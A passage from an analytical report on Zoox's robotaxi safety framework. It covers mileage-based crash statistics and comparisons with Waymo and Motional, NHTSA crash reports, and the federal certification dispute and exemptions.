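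The target also depends on the mix of roads. If faster roads grew from 40% to 80% of the miles, the human rate would fall to 2.4 and the target to 1.2. Version A would then have no margin left, even if its own risk stayed the same. For this reason, Zoox ties the estimate to a particular operational design domain, and a clearance for one set of streets doesn't apply to another.

Adding everything up also lets an improvement in one area offset a deterioration in another, so a version that protected riders better and pedestrians slightly worse could have the same total. Waymo uses a finer breakdown, with criteria for driving behaviour that take account of how severe a conflict could be and the vehicle's role in it (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*). However, Zoox also tracks near misses, traffic-rule violations and operational measures alongside CIF,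 and these form part of clearance.

### What 3 million miles can show

Zoox relies on calculation partly because its robotaxi has no controls for a test driver. Qi Hommes told Axios that Zoox therefore couldn't just drive a lot of supervised miles, as Waymo did before it removed its drivers. She said Zoox began with a small fleet, compared the fleet's record with the predictions and kept updating the data. With 3 million miles, she said, the company has "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction."

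How well those miles support that confidence depends on the kind of event. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest US death rate, for the first half of 2026, as 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, about 0.03 deaths would be expected over 3 million miles. The full-year rate for 2025, 1.10 in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), gives almost the same result.

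Human drivers with an average fatality rate would have a 97% chance of covering 3 million miles without a death. Drivers with ten times that rate would still have a 74% chance, so a fleet's record of no deaths over that distance is very little evidence of its fatality rate. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the national average, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death.

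Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 90 times Zoox's total. The table applies rates for human drivers to both distances. The death rate is national and includes motorways, while the other rates are Waymo's human benchmarks for surface streets in the cities where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 3 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles |
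|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.0102 | 0.03 | 2.8 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.6 | 57 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 4.8 | 437 |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 3.77 | 11 | 1,023 |

Three million miles are enough to provide some evidence about crashes that cause any injury. Human drivers would have about 11 such crashes over that distance, and by chance alone they would have five or fewer only about 3% of the time. If Zoox's robotaxis had five or fewer, that would be fairly good evidence that they injure people less often than human drivers do. The expected number varies by city, from about 6 at Phoenix's rate to 20 at San Francisco's.

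Minor collisions are more common still. The Next Web reported that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, enough to estimate a rate to within about a fifth if the matching mileage were known. The human rate is harder to estimate. Among Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and Waymo says nobody can yet estimate a human benchmark for such contacts with much certainty. For deaths, the national count is good, but Zoox has driven far too few miles for a comparison.

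It is still right to check predictions against the fleet's record, which should reveal a large error in the predicted number of collisions but may not reveal a smaller one. In the worked example, version A, which passes, would average 3.6 collisions over 3 million miles, and version B, which fails, would average 5.4. A fleet that had four collisions over that distance could easily be running either version.

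Zoox also changes its software as it accumulates miles. It replaced the version in the smoke recall after less than three months on the road, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA. Zoox therefore drove much of the 3 million miles with earlier versions, and a new version can reintroduce old errors or add new ones.

### Rare dangers and the "nominal" driver

Zoox acknowledges that CIF can't deal adequately with rare collision avoidance scenarios. For example, if a child ran out in a particular way once in every 50 million fleet miles, a robotaxi that hit the child every time would add only 0.02 collisions per million miles, and version A would still pass easily. Zoox therefore keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies, many of them involving vulnerable road users. To pass, the robotaxi must do at least as well as "nominal human drivers".

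Comparison with a nominal driver could be stricter than comparison with national crash rates, which include drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. A nominal driver is presumably sober and paying attention, though Zoox doesn't define the term.

Waymo has run comparable tests for years. Waymo (2022) described staging scenes on its closed course, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd, and recording them to reproduce in simulation. For this kind of comparison, Waymo uses NIEON, a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict.

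In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that such models start too late, because they compare reactions once a hazard is visible and leave out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. In January 2026 a Zoox robotaxi struck the opening door of a parked car, perhaps causing a minor hand injury, and Zoox said the contact was "unavoidable". Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, for instance because somebody had just parked, and moved over or slowed down. He raises a similar question about a Waymo car that hit a child near a school during drop-off that month. Waymo argued that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed.

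The physics supports Koopman. Suppose a child steps out 8 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared. From 25 mph, the car needs about 9 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly. From 15 mph, it needs less than 7 metres, including the distance it travels during a half-second reaction delay. A test that begins at 25 mph with the child already in view would show the crash as unavoidable.

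Koopman considers conflict-based models useful but incomplete, and his objection affects Zoox's two measures differently. In CIF, a simulated collision lowers the estimated miles per event whether or not a human could have avoided it, so a robotaxi that approaches hidden dangers too fast should score worse. In the rare-scenario set, the outcome depends on where each simulation begins and whether the nominal driver is allowed to slow down before the hazard appears, and Zoox has published neither detail.

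## What outsiders can check and how they judge Zoox's openness

Journalists received Zoox's 2021 report and its 2026 framework differently. When the 2021 report, Zoox's second safety report, came out in June, Hawkins wrote in The Verge article *How to build a driverless vehicle that doesn’t make you barf* that companies use such assessments as "a glossy marketing tool". He said they generally leave out fleet size, total miles and the disengagement rate, which is how often a safety driver has to take over from the software.

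Five years later The Next Web found the engineering in the framework "specific enough to argue with", but complained that the safety margin and fleet figure were missing. Without them, an engineer can argue about whether Zoox should add its three risk estimates together, but can't tell whether the total is half the human crash rate or just below it. Axios wrote that regulators, academics and safety experts now had something concrete to scrutinize, but that the framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

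### What Zoox promised in 2021

Rosekind told Hawkins that Zoox intended to be as open as Waymo, which had recently published a report on more than 6 million miles of driving, including dozens of crashes and near misses. He said trust required "data, transparency, and experience", and that Zoox would soon release crash data and had planned "a series of reports".

Zoox did publish the report on operations, but it doesn't seem to have published the ones on collision avoidance, the vehicle's lights and sounds, or its response to emergency vehicles. The guides for police and fire crews explain what people should do around a robotaxi, not how reliably the robotaxi detects a siren.

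Zoox does not seem to have released its crash data as a set that anyone could analyse. It has described individual collisions in recall reports, which federal rules require, and Hommes gave Axios a total mileage.

### Zoox, Waymo and Motional

Axios calls Waymo's transparency industry-leading, so Waymo is the obvious company to compare with Zoox. Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, is closer to Zoox in mileage and describes its record in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026).

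| | Zoox | Waymo | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | About 3 million | 271.3 million without a human driver | More than 2 million |
| Where the record appears | Press interview | Web page with downloadable data | Its VSSA |
| Crash record | No rate published | Rates by severity and city, beside human benchmarks | "Without an at-fault incident" |
| Stated goal | "Significantly safer" than human drivers | No unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as well as a competent human |
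| Outside checks | Laboratory tests of the vehicle, results unpublished | Insurance institute's study of crashes | Insurance institute's rating of the base car |

Waymo publishes enough for readers to test its main claims. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 57 crashes with serious injury or death over Waymo's mileage to June, so a 95% reduction would leave about three. Readers can check the federal crash reports to see whether there were more.

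The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, has also studied Waymo's crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reported an overall crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, but Austin was apparently an exception, which the overall figure alone would not show. Zoox also plans to charge for rides in Austin, and it has not published a crash rate for any city.

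Motional's record is less informative than it sounds, because who counts as "at fault" depends on who decides. The following driver is often blamed for a rear-end crash, yet NHTSA concluded that Zoox's braking had contributed to its rear-end crashes in 2024. Motional also still had people in the cars supervising its Las Vegas rides when it published the assessment, and they may deserve some of the credit.

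In other ways Motional is more open than Zoox. It gives cybersecurity and data recording their own sections, and it names the body that decides on each software release, a Safety Review Board made up of company leaders. Its robotaxi is a version of the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an ordinary production car that the IIHS has rated "Top Safety Pick +". Zoox told NHTSA in 2022 that it had hired many of the same test laboratories that the agency uses. That is reassuring, but Zoox passengers have nothing like the Ioniq's public rating to look up.

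### Federal crash reports

In 2021 Hawkins wrote that federal rules still did not require companies to submit information about their testing. NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), issued the same year, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and NHTSA publishes the reports. A typical report gives the month, city, vehicle, speed and a short narrative.

These reports have already helped to expose a defect. On 10 May 2024, NHTSA (2024) opened an investigation into Zoox's hard braking because of two crashes. It recorded the prompt as "SGO Review", meaning that its staff found the problem by reading crash reports. The investigation did not depend on what Zoox chose to tell the public, and it ended in Zoox's first recall of 2025.

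The Next Web reported that NHTSA had counted 123 Zoox collisions. Dividing that count by Zoox's 3 million miles gives 41 collisions per million miles, or about one every 24,000 miles. This rate means very little because the count runs only to March 2026, while Zoox gave the mileage in August. The federal reports also cover both Highlander test cars and robotaxis, and it isn't clear whether the 3 million miles do.

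Some entries may not belong in the count. In January 2025, a car rear-ended a Zoox Highlander at a stop sign in Las Vegas, and the Zoox operator later reported neck pain. The summary in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-9967*, a third-party copy of the federal report, lists the automated driving system as engaged, but the narrative describes the Highlander as "operating in manual mode".

Even a correct count of collisions would combine those caused by the robotaxi with those caused by other people. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10246* describes a February 2025 collision in which an SUV hit a Zoox robotaxi waiting at a red light in San Francisco, and the SUV's driver left without exchanging details. A count would treat that collision the same as one caused by a Zoox robotaxi braking needlessly. Readers can distinguish the two only from the narrative, and sometimes only from the vehicle's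 own data.

An incident rate that ignores fault can still be useful because it avoids arguments over blame, but nobody can calculate one from the federal reports alone. The IIHS has pointed out that most companies don't report their mileage and that there is no clear standard for which incidents they must report (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*).

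Zoox or NHTSA could fill part of the gap by publishing the monthly robotaxi mileage that the August 2025 exemption required.

### The certification dispute

For three years, Zoox and NHTSA disagreed about whether the robotaxi complied with federal motor vehicle safety standards. The dispute concerned equipment such as pedals, wipers and mirrors, not how well the vehicle drives.

Zoox certified the vehicle on 30 June 2022 and announced it in a press release. In September, NHTSA sent the company a Special Order, a formal demand for information. In its November reply, Zoox (2022) argued that the law defines a safety standard as a minimum level of performance and that NHTSA should not use one to dictate a design. Zoox had assessed 20 standards with NHTSA's published test procedures and four with minor adjustments. For three more, it devised its own way of applying the controls.

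Zoox also cited cases in which NHTSA had read an old rule flexibly to accommodate new technology. In 1999, for example, the agency accepted a hybrid car with a stop-start engine, although a literal reading of the rule on starters would have excluded it.

That precedent helps Zoox less than it appears to, because NHTSA interpreted the rules in 1999, whereas Zoox interpreted them itself in 2022 and then attached the label. But US law leaves certification to manufacturers, who must take reasonable care but don't have to submit evidence first. Outsiders can't judge how well Zoox supported its reading, because the public copy of the letter leaves most of Zoox's answers blank. For instance, NHTSA asked for the vehicle's maximum speed and ODD, and Zoox answered in a confidential file.

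NHTSA (2023) opened investigation AQ23001 on 3 March 2023 to examine the process and technical data behind the certification. The investigation was still open in autumn 2024, when Levinson announced a wider rollout. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, said Zoox was "putting a foot over the red line". Hawkins (2024), in *Is Amazon’s robotaxi company trying to sidestep federal safety laws?*, reported Brooks's view that putting the vehicles on public roads would break the law.

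NHTSA staff then inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024 the agency sent Zoox a report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances", according to NHTSA's later summary of the case. NHTSA did not publish the findings at the time. They became public through a records request and a Washington Post article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also ran. In the article, Koopman described Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later".

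On 5 June 2025 Zoox asked for an exemption to run a demonstration service. In the request, Zoox (2025) said it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS". It acknowledged that NHTSA read the standards as requiring hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. Zoox expected to keep its robotaxis on the road while the agency considered the request.

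NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the investigation. Zoox had not conceded that it broke the rules, but the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that, as a condition of the exemption, the company would remove or cover all statements that the vehicles complied with the federal standards. NHTSA also required labels inside and outside the vehicle warning that it was exempt from some of those standards.

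The exemption letter is also a better public source than the framework on where the robotaxi could drive. NHTSA confined the robotaxi to approved routes with posted limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. It barred driving in snow, heavy rain and winds above 25 mph. It also permitted remote driving, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation", for short tasks such as recovering a vehicle. This differs from TeleGuidance, whose staff only advise.

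### The application for a commercial exemption

Zoox could not keep fares under the demonstration exemption. On 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving it, the company applied for a commercial one. The application covered parts of eight standards, on defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and occupant crash protection. NHTSA asked for comments the following March in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) and received 120.

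Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of the material confidential. The public could read only redacted versions of the application, its appendices and Zoox's answers to the agency's follow-up questions.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, objected that Zoox had given too little detail about the places, weather and traffic in which the vehicle can drive safely. It also raised cybersecurity and asked how passengers would get out after a crash or system failure. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told Funk and O'Neil that "there really was no data behind the promises."

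Zoox has publicly answered the objection about getting out of the vehicle. The doors have an emergency release, and backup batteries can open them if the main power fails. The other objections are harder to assess, because the missing detail may have been in the parts that Zoox gave to NHTSA but withheld from the public. Outsiders disagreed even about whether Zoox had supplied any data. The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market research group that supported the application, referred to "the data that Zoox has provided".

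The unions also argued on legal grounds that exemptions are meant to be narrow, and that NHTSA should write enforceable standards for automated vehicles instead of "governing by exemption". R Street, by contrast, argued that the existing rules assume a human driver, so applying them to a vehicle without one adds no safety. It wanted NHTSA to judge outcomes, and expected a supervised deployment to produce data for better rules. MEMA (2026), an association of vehicle suppliers, made similar arguments. The American Council of the Blind (2026) supported the application because its members need accessible transport, though it too wanted strict federal monitoring.

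R Street is surely right about wipers, which do little for a vehicle with no driver looking through the windscreen. But judging a robotaxi by its outcomes requires crash rates, and Zoox had not published any.

### What "at least equal" compares

NHTSA announced on 30 July 2026 that it had approved the exemption. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, 2026).

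The legal basis for the exemption, according to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, is that complying with the eight standards would prevent Zoox from selling or deploying a vehicle with "an overall safety level at least equal" to that of a fully compliant one. This means Zoox had to show that its vehicle, without the required equipment, is at least as safe as a vehicle that has it.

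One comparison is whether the robotaxi can stop as well on an electronic command as an ordinary car does when a driver presses the pedal. Another is whether sensors can replace mirrors for rear visibility. A vehicle could pass every such comparison and still misjudge a car coming out of a driveway, as a Zoox robotaxi did in April 2025.

Zoox's human benchmark compares how often its robotaxis and human drivers crash over the same distance on similar roads. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) don't specify how well a person must drive, so a compliant car still meets them if its driver is drunk. The law requires equal safety, while Zoox says it is aiming for "significantly safer".

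NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, drew a similar distinction in a Reuters interview that Carrier Management (2026) carried. He said the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that NHTSA still wanted to ensure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. The agency asked Zoox about that system and had to find that the exemption was in the public interest, but neither step required it to confirm that the robotaxi crashes less often than human drivers do.

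Congress has considered a test closer to Zoox's own claim, though for commercial vehicles. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the BUILD 250 Act, a House draft from May 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to document that an automated commercial vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. Their safety case would have to include a full description of the ODD and a cybersecurity plan, which Zoox's framework lacks.

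### Oversight after approval

NHTSA deals with the driving system mainly through conditions that it can change. It issues "Operational Authorizations", which set what the fleet may do and can expand as the technology matures. Baker Donelson lists the main duties that come with them:

- Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times and keep the vehicles out of adverse weather.
- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
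- It must report each month on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations.
- After an incident it must hand over crash data, video and police reports within set periods.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger and orders it to.

The unions had asked NHTSA to approve any change to the operating conditions in advance and to collect data on malfunctions and remote interventions. The authorizations come fairly close to meeting the first request. NHTSA can also suspend or revoke permission, which gives Zoox a strong reason to report honestly.

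Most of this information goes to the regulator, but Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles operate, according to Carrier Management. These maps supply part of the ODD that the framework leaves out. NHTSA intends to use the reported data to help develop a national standard for automated driving, and Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration.
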